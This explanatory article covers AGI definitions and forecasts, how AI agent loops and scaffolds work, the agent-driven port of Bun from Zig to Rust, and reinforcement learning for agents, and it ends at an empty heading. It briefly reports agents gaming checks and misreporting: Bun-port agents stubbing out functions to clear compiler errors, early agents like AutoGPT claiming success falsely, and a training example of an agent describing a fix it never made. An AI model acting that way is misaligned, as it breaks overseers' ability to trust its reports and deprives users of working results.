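# AI agents and frontier-model trends as evidence of progress toward AGI

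## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. Several companies say they intend to build it. Since 2024, their best systems have changed from programs that answer questions into agents, which use tools and carry out tasks that take skilled people hours. Analysts track this change using the length of the tasks the systems complete, their scores on standard tests, and records of real work. Some analysts extrapolate these trends and conclude that AGI is at most a few years away.

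The argument over such conclusions sharpened in November 2026 after METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, brought its forecast forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expected AI that could take over AI research to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The writer Ramez Naam replied in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* with figures from inside OpenAI and Google on how their own researchers use AI. He argued that the best-known charts may be accurate about the tests behind them but greatly overstate what the systems do in real work.

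### Models and agents

A language model is a program that predicts text. It is a neural network, which means its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. During training, developers split text into short pieces called tokens and adjust the numbers until the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. To write, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and predicts again, often thousands of times. Further training turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions, and many current models also take in images and sound. In ordinary use, the numbers stay fixed once training ends. During a conversation, the model relies on those numbers and the text it has been given, so it does not learn on the job as a new employee would.

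A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023, and GPT-5 was one in 2025. A trend "at the frontier" therefore connects the best results of successive models, usually from several companies, rather than tracking the progress of a single system. Outsiders see these results late because developers use new models internally before releasing them.

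An agent is a model that software runs in a loop. The model receives a goal, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until the task ends. Given a report of a software bug, it might open some files, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try something else. The software that runs the loop, called a scaffold or harness, supplies the tools and manages how much of its earlier work the model can see. The quality of the scaffold can raise or lower a model's results, so an agent's test score reflects the model and the scaffold together.

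### Definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technologies to describe systems that rival the human brain and can take the place of human intelligence in industry or war. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel later popularised it among computer scientists, using it to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), including Legg, point out in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that this definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Much of the disagreement since then comes from different choices of tasks and people.

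OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Economic value gives analysts something to measure, and the word "autonomous" seems to exclude a system that needs a person to steer it through each step. Morris and colleagues see two problems with this definition. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no well-defined price. Law or custom may also keep a system out of a job it could do, in which case counting the work it actually performs would understate its ability. Read literally, the definition also covers physical work such as plumbing and surgery, though Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement by OpenAI's chief executive, keeps AGI in the company's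 mission but does not define the term.

Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed measuring progress toward AGI on a scale instead of setting a single threshold. They rate a system on generality, the range of tasks it can handle, and on performance, how well it does them compared with adults who have the relevant skill. The lowest rating for an AI system, "Emerging", means it performs about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" starts at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. It doesn't have to do physical tasks or be deployed, as long as it has been shown to be capable of the cognitive ones. They rate autonomy on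 a separate scale, because people may choose to keep a capable system under close control.

On this scale, OpenAI's threshold best matches Exceptional, while most of the older definitions sit at Competent, so "AGI" can refer to widely different levels. Morris and colleagues did not supply a test. They left open which tasks belong in the set and what share of them a system must pass, though they guessed that the share would be very high and probably short of 100%.

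Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, went to psychology for their test. Their standard is the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make that measurable they took the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on human ability tests, and split intelligence into ten abilities worth 10% each:

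- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

A system that scores 100% counts as an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. The equal weights were chosen to favour breadth, and different weights would give different totals.

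Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score measures human-level ability, not economic value, and does not directly predict automation. A system could score 100% and still lack the specialised know-how that many jobs require, while one scoring well below 100% could automate a good deal of work that doesn't use its weak abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to its levels of AGI, similarly classifies the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of definitions, notes that the psychological approach leaves unclear whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when a person prompts it, an ambiguity that matters for agents.

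The Forecasting Research Institute gives its panel of AI experts and practised forecasters a more demanding standard. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Expert AGI on the Google DeepMind scale uses the same percentile, but Morris and colleagues require that level on most tasks, while the institute requires it in every such occupation, so an AI that fell short in even one would not qualify.

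Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, uses lists of tests to define AGI in its two AGI questions, so that a referee can apply the definitions. The easier question, on "weakly general" AI, requires a single software system, not a bundle of specialised programs, to meet several criteria that a typical college-educated person could easily meet (Metaculus, 2023). One is a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and a human and try to tell them apart. If people dispute whether a system has met the criteria, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote.

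The harder Metaculus question concerns the first "general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, gives the central criterion as a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine. The system must also pass tests of expert knowledge and robotics. The standard is what some humans can do, which is much higher than what a typical graduate can do. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers-advice organisation, finds this definition both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind other abilities, so a system that already does remote office work could fail on robotics alone. Yet none of the criteria test long projects or original scientific insight, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

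Assessments of how close GPT-4 came to AGI differ widely, and the differences don't depend on disagreement about what it could do. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that GPT-4 and its rivals were already AGI because generality was the key property and these models could attempt a very wide range of tasks in many languages. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality was crucial but rated the same generation of models as only "Emerging" because they performed below a median skilled adult on most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues put GPT-4 only about a quarter of the way to AGI.

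### The forecasters' milestones

The AI Futures Project forecasts narrower milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder (AC) as AI whose coding help the leading AI company would keep if it had to choose between that help and its human programmers. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is good enough at research as a whole that the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Superintelligence is a level above TED-AI, and the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes it as much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

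The choices are all-or-nothing, which makes them easier to picture, but a company could have a superhuman AI researcher and still employ people, because people and AI together might do better than either alone. The milestone also doesn't require broad ability. An AI that ran a research laboratory superbly but gave poor legal advice would be an SAR and would fail the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI.

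The narrow milestone is expected to lead to the broad one through recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI, which speeds it up further. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes the expected sequence, in which a company with an SAR uses it to build better AI and quickly ends up with TED-AI or superintelligence. Someone could accept the definition of an SAR but reject this prediction about what it would do. Mowshowitz also warns that "timelines" can refer to quite different events, such as the arrival of a capability, its first effects on the physical world, or the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

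### The argument in four premises

Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, quotes a critic who puts the case for early AGI in one line: "Extrapolation of such trends suggests very short timelines." The trends in question are METR's time horizons (the length of task that models can complete), the Epoch Capabilities Index (a single score that combines many tests) and RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. Written out, the inference has four premises:

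1. Measured ability is growing at a known rate.
2. The growth will continue.
3. What the tests measure carries over to work in general.
4. At some measured level, a system counts as AGI.

Measuring the rate of progress requires tests that still separate the best models from one another and a scale on which a step means the same at the top as at the bottom. Both conditions get harder to meet as models improve. In January, METR (2026) put the historical error in its time horizons at about a factor of two in each direction, with larger errors for the newest models, which were beginning to exhaust its tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

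Uncertainty about the current level of ability affects a forecast less than uncertainty about its growth rate. If ability is now *H*₀ and doubles every *T* months, it will reach a target *H*\* in *T* × log₂(*H*\*/*H*₀) months. A factor-of-two error in *H*₀ changes the wait by one doubling time, while an error in *T* changes the whole wait proportionally. For example, a hundredfold gap takes about 27 months to close if ability doubles every four months, and about 53 if it doubles every eight.

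Continued growth depends on what has driven it so far, chiefly computing power, money, data and the work of researchers. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, accuses forecasters of the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby doubles its weight in its first months, but nobody expects it to keep doubling into adulthood. The comparison is a fair reason not to extend a curve merely because it has been smooth. But it doesn't help predict when AI progress will slow, since doctors know roughly when children stop growing and there is no such record for AI. Extending the curve would instead underestimate progress if AI is already speeding up its own development.

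The test results can predict ability at other work only if the two keep a steady relation, though they need not be equal. METR found that time horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where the model has to operate a computer by sight. If ability in the weaker field grows at the same rate, it lags by five to seven doublings. If the gap keeps widening, as Naam argues it does for real research work, dates projected from the charts do not apply to the weaker field. People who expect recursive self-improvement need the relation to hold only for AI research, because they expect the rest of the economy to follow.

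The last premise requires a point on the scale that corresponds to the milestone, and forecasters have had trouble finding one. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, because they are less uncertain about how much uplift full automation would require. Broad definitions make the difficulty worse. A system is better than good professionals in every occupation only if it is better in its weakest one, but an average over many tests can rise for a long time without any change in the weakest ability. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, GPT-5's total score was more than double GPT-4's, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories.

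## What can an agent do that earlier language models could not?

A language model that gives a single answer can suggest a plausible fix for an error message that a programmer pastes into a chat, but it can't open the faulty file or run the program to check the fix. In 2023 the programmer usually copied the suggestion into the program, ran it and pasted the next error back into the chat. An agent does these steps itself. Because the model gets new information as it works, it can correct a wrong guess before anyone sees it.

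Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes agents from workflows. Both can call a model several times, but in a workflow, code written in advance fixes the order of the steps, as in a program that always drafts an advertisement and then translates it. In an agent, the model decides what to do next from what it has found so far. That makes agents suitable for problems whose steps nobody can predict, but they cost more, and an early mistake can lead to others. Anthropic advises developers to use the simplest arrangement that works, which is often not an agent.

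### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works. Most agents follow the same pattern, which looks like this in simplified form:

```
state = goal + instructions + list of tools

repeat until the step limit:
    read state
    reason about what to do next
    choose a tool call, or write a final message
    if there is a final message: stop
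    result = run the tool call
    state = state + reasoning + tool call + result
    if state is too long: replace it with a summary
```

The model does the reading, reasoning and choosing, and the scaffold does the rest. Each pass is a new call to the model, so the model has access to its earlier steps only because the scaffold includes them in the input text.

Suppose a customer of an online shop reports that the site crashes when she removes the last item from her basket. An agent with tools for searching, reading and editing files and for running tests might proceed as follows:

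1. The model searches the code for "basket" and opens a file that calculates the average price of the items. The code divides the total by the number of items, so an empty basket makes it divide by zero.
2. The model writes a test that empties a basket, and runs it. The test crashes, which confirms the cause.
3. The model changes the code to return zero for an empty basket. The new test passes.
4. The model runs all the shop's other tests, and one fails. The checkout page hides the average price when there is none to show, but now displays a price of zero.
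5. The model changes the code to return "no value" instead of zero and runs everything again. All the tests pass.
6. The model writes a message describing the repair, and the loop stops.

A model answering once might well have guessed that the code divided by zero, but it could not have known about the checkout page, because the customer hadn't mentioned it in the report.

The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a message, so the model normally decides when the job is done. Because it may be wrong, developers often limit the number of steps, and some agents pause at set points for a person to check the work.

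### What the scaffold adds

Tools let a model get facts that it doesn't have and change things outside the conversation. Their design affects how many mistakes the model makes. When Anthropic built an agent to repair software, its engineers spent more time improving the tools than the main instructions. The model often got file locations wrong after moving to another folder, so the engineers made the tool accept only full file paths, and Anthropic reports that those mistakes stopped.

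A plan helps when a task has too many parts to handle at once. Codex gives the model a tool for writing and revising a list of steps. For bigger jobs, the plan can be stored in files outside the conversation. AI Engineer (2026), a conference for developers, describes a harness that starts from a request such as "build a Slack clone". An initial agent turns the request into a list of features, each marked as passing or failing its tests, and sets up a progress file and a history of the code. If a later session fails, the next one can continue from these records.

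Memory is a problem because a model can process only a limited amount of text in one call, called its context window. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result uses up some of that window. Performance can fall well before the window is full. The Decoder explains that a model relates every token to every other token, so the number of relationships grows with the square of the text's length and the right detail becomes harder to find. Anthropic says that as texts get longer, models gradually become less precise at finding information and reasoning across them.

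The usual remedy is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces a long history with a short summary. Codex does this automatically when the text passes a set length. Summaries can lose details that matter later, which is one reason to keep notes in files as well. Limited memory can also affect behaviour unexpectedly. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so engineers changed the scaffold to restart it with a fresh context.

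An agent can catch its earlier mistakes by checking its work. The best checks come from outside the model, such as a test that fails or a program that fails to run. Where no such test exists, developers can have a second model judge the work. InfoQ (2026) describes an Anthropic harness that uses separate agents for planning, production and evaluation, though people still have to set the criteria and calibrate the scores at the start. A model that evaluates another's work can miss the same mistakes, so its approval is weaker evidence than a passed test.

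A main agent can also hand parts of the job to sub-agents, each with its own context window. The sub-agents save time by working in parallel, and each returns only a short summary, so the details of every search don't fill up the main agent's context. But sub-agents can interfere with each other if they change the same files, so someone has to divide up the work and combine the results.

Models now need less scaffolding than they used to. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of the standing instructions in its coding agent, Claude Code, for its more advanced models. Some parts of a scaffold become unnecessary as the weaknesses they make up for disappear.

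### Early agents

The loop is older than the agents that made it useful. *ReAct* (2022), whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting", had a language model alternate between writing thoughts and taking actions. It expanded the set of available actions, such as searching an encyclopedia, to include writing any piece of language. A thought changes nothing outside the model, but it stays in the text and can guide the next action. People showed the model how to do this with a few worked examples, and in the paper's experiments, combining reasoning and acting did better than either alone.

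*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later challenged the explanation for this success. It varied the examples and the thoughts in prompts for tasks including AlfWorld, a text game about household chores. Performance depended mostly on how closely the examples resembled the task, and hardly at all on mixing thoughts with actions. Even swapping words for synonyms could harm it. These experiments tested models that learn the pattern from examples in the prompt, so they are weaker evidence about newer models trained to act as agents. They do show that an agent can write a sensible-looking plan and succeed for some other reason.

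AutoGPT, which Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, applied a similar loop to much broader goals. A user could ask it to research a market or start a business, and GPT-4 would write its own list of tasks and work through them using web searches and files. BabyAGI, by Yohei Nakajima, also generated its own task list. Both attracted wide interest, but they usually failed at long tasks because they repeated earlier steps, drifted from the goal or reported success without having achieved it.

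Early agents built on GPT-4 had most of the parts of a modern agent, but they worked badly. The standard version of GPT-4 could handle only about 8,000 tokens at a time, so the agents soon lost track of what they had done. OpenAI had trained it mainly to answer people, and reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools became common only later. The agents also had no quick way to check their work on broad goals such as market research, so mistakes went unnoticed and later steps built on them.

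### The arithmetic of long tasks

Small error rates compound over many steps. If each of a task's *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the task, the chance of success is *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, an agent completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 90%.

Now suppose that the agent notices a fraction *r* of its errors and retries each of those steps once. A step then succeeds either at the first attempt or after an error that the agent notices and corrects, so its probability of success becomes:

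*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *p*

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time (*p*), notices 90% of its errors (*r*), and retries those steps once, its success rate per step rises to about 99.89%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Noticing 90% of errors therefore helps about as much as making a tenth as many.

| Success per step | Errors noticed and retried once | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
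|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99% | Half | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 34% |
| 99.9% | None | 90% | 37% |

This helps explain why agents can improve abruptly on long tasks. A model that detects slightly more of its mistakes may seem no different in a short conversation but complete many more 100-step jobs. The table also shows that a level of reliability good enough for 100 steps is far too low for 1,000.

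The calculation assumes that an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at another, and that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. Neither assumption holds for real agents. A model that misunderstands the goal may get every later step wrong and repeat the mistake when it retries. But many errors do no lasting damage, and an agent can often repair one many steps later.

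METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives some evidence of how far real results depart from the simple model of independent slips. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If independent slips caused most failures, the agent should have sometimes passed and sometimes failed on nearly all of these tasks, since they are similar in length. The split suggests that many failures come from something the model can't do or doesn't understand, in which case trying again won't help much. Recovery helps most when the agent can tell what went wrong and try a different approach.

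### A large case: porting Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a toolkit for building and running JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Translating it by hand would have held up other work for about a year. Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, which requires programmers to make sure the computer's memory is released correctly. Mistakes in doing so had caused repeated crashes and leaks. Rust rejects many such mistakes before a program can run.

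Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner used about 50 workflows, each a loop that gave tasks to agents, had other agents review the results and then applied corrections. The loop set the order of the stages, while each agent decided how to do its own part. At peak, 64 agents ran at once. At least two reviewers checked each coding agent's changes without seeing its reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume that the code was wrong.

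The compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, reported about 16,000 errors in the first complete translation, and the agents used these as their task list. Once the program could run, they worked through the failing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version when it passed the whole test suite, more than a million individual checks, on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports. At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000.

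Sumner planned the translation and supervised it closely. He chose to translate everything at once and keep the original structure. He spent three hours working out with the model how to convert Zig patterns into Rust, read the resulting guide, and tried the method on three files before starting on the rest. He then watched the agents' output for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he preferred to change the instructions rather than correct the code himself.

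Within two minutes of starting on the full set of files, agents were undoing each other's unfinished work, so Sumner banned the commands that allowed it and split the agents among four copies of the code. Later, when told to get the program to compile, agents replaced some faulty functions with empty placeholders, which removed the compiler errors without making the functions work. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. A person had noticed the fault, and this one change to the instructions corrected the behaviour of dozens of agents.

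The new version passed the tests, but the port still introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer did. Sumner says the team has fixed them all. Several arose because nearly identical code behaves differently in the two languages. For example, a check that ran in every version of the Zig program was missing from the released version of the Rust one, along with a necessary action inside the check.

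Kelley (2026), who created Zig, raises a broader objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asking why a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the old code should be trusted to approve a million new lines that people hadn't reviewed. The regressions support his objection, but the tests weren't the only check. Rust's compiler catches many of the memory errors that the old tests had missed, though it can't guarantee that memory is handled correctly in the about 4% of the new code marked "unsafe".

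Evidence from outside the project suggests that the port worked for at least some demanding uses. Prisma, a company that hosts software on Bun, tested the Rust version for two faults it had encountered in the old version. Repeatedly reading the same file had pushed the old version past 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version stayed near 118 megabytes over 4,096 rounds. The Rust version also recovered its database connections after a pause, which the old version had failed to do. Prisma put the Rust version into service but said that the unsafe code still needed auditing. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, confirming that Anthropic was already distributing the new Bun to its users.

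The stable release followed on 20 August, as Sumner and colleagues (2026) announced in *Bun 1.4*. An update two weeks later fixed 202 issues (Sumner, 2026), but that total doesn't separate faults introduced by the port from older ones.

The speed of the port is well documented, but how much labour it saved is less certain. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, but nobody did the job by hand for comparison. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and made the model used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He gives no count of how often he stepped in, so his account can't show how the agents would have done with less supervision or with a supervisor who didn't know the code. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a newsletter for software engineers, lists three conditions for repeating the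 result: a motivated engineer who knows the program very well, an extremely thorough test suite and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will go.

The port was also an unusually well-defined task. The old program showed in detail what the new one should do, and agents could translate most files separately. Under METR's rule for measuring tasks, a thousand one-hour problems that different people could solve separately count as a thousand short tasks, not as one thousand-hour task. Some of the port did need longer chains of work, especially where fixing one fault revealed another. Still, the number of lines is a better measure of how much work the agents did than of how difficult any part of it was.

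A newer project involved more invention, because the AI agents had no finished proof to translate. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a small JavaScript engine with a mathematical proof that it never gets stuck on any input. Agents helped produce the proof, which is 75 times as long as the code, in four weeks. They used Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. One researcher set the goals, steered the design and checked that the statement being proved was the right one. In both projects, software could reject wrong work quickly and easily, while a person decided what would count as right.

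### Autonomy and generality

Autonomy is how much a system can do without a person directing it, and Morris and colleagues rate it separately from generality. A robot vacuum cleaner can clean a house without help but can't do anything else. A chatbot can discuss almost any subject, but it waits for a person to reply after each answer.

During the Bun port, agents fixed compiler errors from midnight until 11:30 in the morning while Sumner and his team got some sleep. That is a high degree of autonomy, but much of it depended on the task, because the agents could use the compiler to find errors and check their repairs. If the same agents had to redesign Bun to suit its users better, no program could check whether they had succeeded, and a person would have to judge the results far more often. Anthropic gives similar reasons for the success of agents in programming, where tests can verify a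 solution, and in customer support, where a company can record whether it resolved a complaint.

How long an agent runs is therefore poor evidence of generality. It doesn't even directly measure ability, since a slow agent may take hours on a task that a better one finishes in minutes. METR's time horizons avoid that problem by measuring a task's length by how long it takes people, but METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a long horizon isn't evidence of generality either.

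## How are models trained to work as agents?

Developers train the model behind an agent first to predict text, then to follow instructions, and then to solve problems by trial and error. The trial-and-error stage uses reinforcement learning (RL), which scores a model's attempts and makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers first used RL heavily on mathematics and programming problems that a model could answer in a single response, and have since extended it to tasks that require many steps and the use of tools.

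### Pretraining and instruction tuning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes most of this sequence for a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text from web pages and e-books. A model at this stage is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or write more questions, because web pages contain both. Its training text also included many worked solutions and programs, and DeepSeek thinks this is why the base model can produce plausible solutions for later training to pick out.

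Some developers then add mid-training, which continues the same kind of prediction on a narrower selection of text that is closer to the tasks used in RL. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) found that in very small models, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems when both used the same amount of computing power.

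Instruction tuning turns the base model into an assistant. Developers collect requests paired with good responses and train the model to predict the responses. They often follow this with RL from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the assistant to give answers that the second model scores highly. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026), a survey of RL for language models, dates this phase to 2022 and 2023, when a typical answer was about 500 tokens long.

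People's written solutions to hard problems usually leave out the false starts and checks that led to them, so a model that copies them gets little practice at noticing mistakes. DeepSeek suspected that human examples might even hold a model back, and tested this by training one without them.

### Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks

A task is verifiable if software can check its result, as with a sum that has a known answer or a program that must pass tests. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 made RL on such tasks famous. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives automatic checking as one reason RL became central to both models.

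To create R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied RL directly to the base model. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and the reasoning was in the required format. During training, the model's success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek trained the model on thousands of readable examples before RL, then did further rounds of tuning and RL.

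The method behind this is policy-gradient learning. A model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible next tokens in each situation. The developer has the model attempt a task, scores the attempt, and calculates how to adjust each number in the network so that the tokens in a good attempt become more likely and those in a bad one less likely. Each adjustment is small, and the process repeats thousands of times, with the updated model making new attempts each time. The developer needs a way to score attempts but doesn't have to show the model a correct solution.

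A score is informative only in comparison with what the model usually achieves, since succeeding at an easy task shows little. The difference between the two is called the advantage. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often about as large as the model, to predict the expected score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, saves that expense by comparing several attempts at the same task. If attempt *i* earns reward *rᵢ*, its advantage is:

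*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose an agent tries four times to fix the bug from the previous section, in which an online shop crashes when a customer empties her basket. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if all the shop's tests pass and 0 otherwise.

| Attempt | What the agent does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Edits the wrong file | 0 | −0.58 |
| B | Returns a price of zero and runs only the new test | 0 | −0.58 |
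| C | Runs all the tests, sees the checkout page fail and returns "no value" instead | 1 | +1.73 |
| D | Describes a repair without making it | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so attempt C's advantage is 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73. Training makes everything the model wrote in attempt C more likely in similar situations, including the command to run all the tests. It makes what the model wrote in the other three attempts less likely. If the model opened an irrelevant file during attempt C, training reinforces that too.

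An attempt with the rarer result has a larger effect on the model. If three of the four attempts had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of 0.58, and the failure −1.73. If all four had succeeded or all four had failed, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the comparison, so a task is useful for training only while the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at it. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore uses a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect attempt.

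The full version of GRPO also limits how much any one update can change the model and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself. DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per update and made 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

### Training in environments with tools

Developers train agents on whole runs of the agent loop, with each run counting as one attempt. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes a set-up for software engineering. The model works through OpenHands, a scaffold with tools for running commands and editing files, and each task has its own isolated copy of the software. An attempt can last 300 turns or an hour, and the scaffold compresses the history to fit a context window of 128,000 tokens. The experiments ran on 64 graphics processors.

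This kind of training is slow and expensive because the model has to make new attempts after each round of updates, and every attempt has to be checked. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering for R1 because the tests took too long, and R1 was not much better than DeepSeek-V3 at that work. Li²SAO's set-up reduces the waiting by updating the model between the steps of attempts that are still running. Other researchers choose tasks that are cheap to run. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses a travel-planning test partly because it runs locally at no cost per call, whereas running agents that search the live web is expensive.

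Developers also need many environments, and they increasingly generate them automatically. *ToolVerse* (2026) turns descriptions of tools into working software, maps which tools produce information that other tools need, and uses the map to compose long tasks. A language model can instead simulate the environment, but it may return made-up results or fail to account for changes the agent has already made.

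The reward can also depend on more than the final result. In *Agent World Model* (2026), a badly formatted tool call ends the attempt with a negative reward, which avoids running the rest of it. Otherwise, a language model, using code that checks the result, gives a reward of 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 for anything else.

### Credit assignment

Chenchen Zhang reports that attempts in agent training run from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one set-up based on real software bugs, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Basic GRPO gives every token the model writes in an attempt the same advantage. If a wrong command on turn 3 ruins the attempt, training discourages dozens of sensible later actions as strongly as the wrong command. Working out which actions helped or hurt the result is called the credit-assignment problem.

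GRPO works despite this because many of the misplaced rewards and penalties cancel out. A pointless file search occurs in failures as well as successes, so over many attempts its rewards and penalties roughly balance. Running all the tests occurs more often in successes, so it is rewarded more than it is penalized. But long attempts contain more pointless actions, and it takes more attempts to tell these from the useful ones. Each long attempt also takes more compute.

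Researchers have proposed many remedies, and Chenchen Zhang's survey counts 56 core methods up to July 2026. The most direct is a process reward, which scores the steps as well as the result. In *DeepSeekMath*, a second model scored each step of a solution, and each token's advantage depended on the scores of the steps that followed. This worked better than scoring only the result.

Process rewards depend on knowing which steps are good. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested them on FrozenLake, a small grid game in which a computer can calculate the exact value of every move. Accurate step scores kept performance steady in the game even when the agent was allowed only a few moves. On a tool-use test where exact values weren't available, methods that spread credit over steps did about as well as ordinary GRPO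 when turns were limited.

Some remedies score each step afterwards. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) revises its estimate of each step's value once the outcome is known. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole attempt with credit for single steps, weighting the two by how improbable the model's response was at each step. Its method had the highest average success rates of those compared on a household text game and a simulated shop, though only with models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network).

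The cleanest way to measure an action's effect is to return to the moment before it, take a different action and compare the outcomes. Chenchen Zhang shows that the average difference is an unbiased estimate of the effect if the researcher restores the situation exactly and keeps everything else the same. Restoring the transcript isn't enough, because files or web pages may have changed in ways the transcript doesn't record. The method therefore works much better for software running in an isolated copy than for the live web or a negotiation with a customer.

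### Test-time compute

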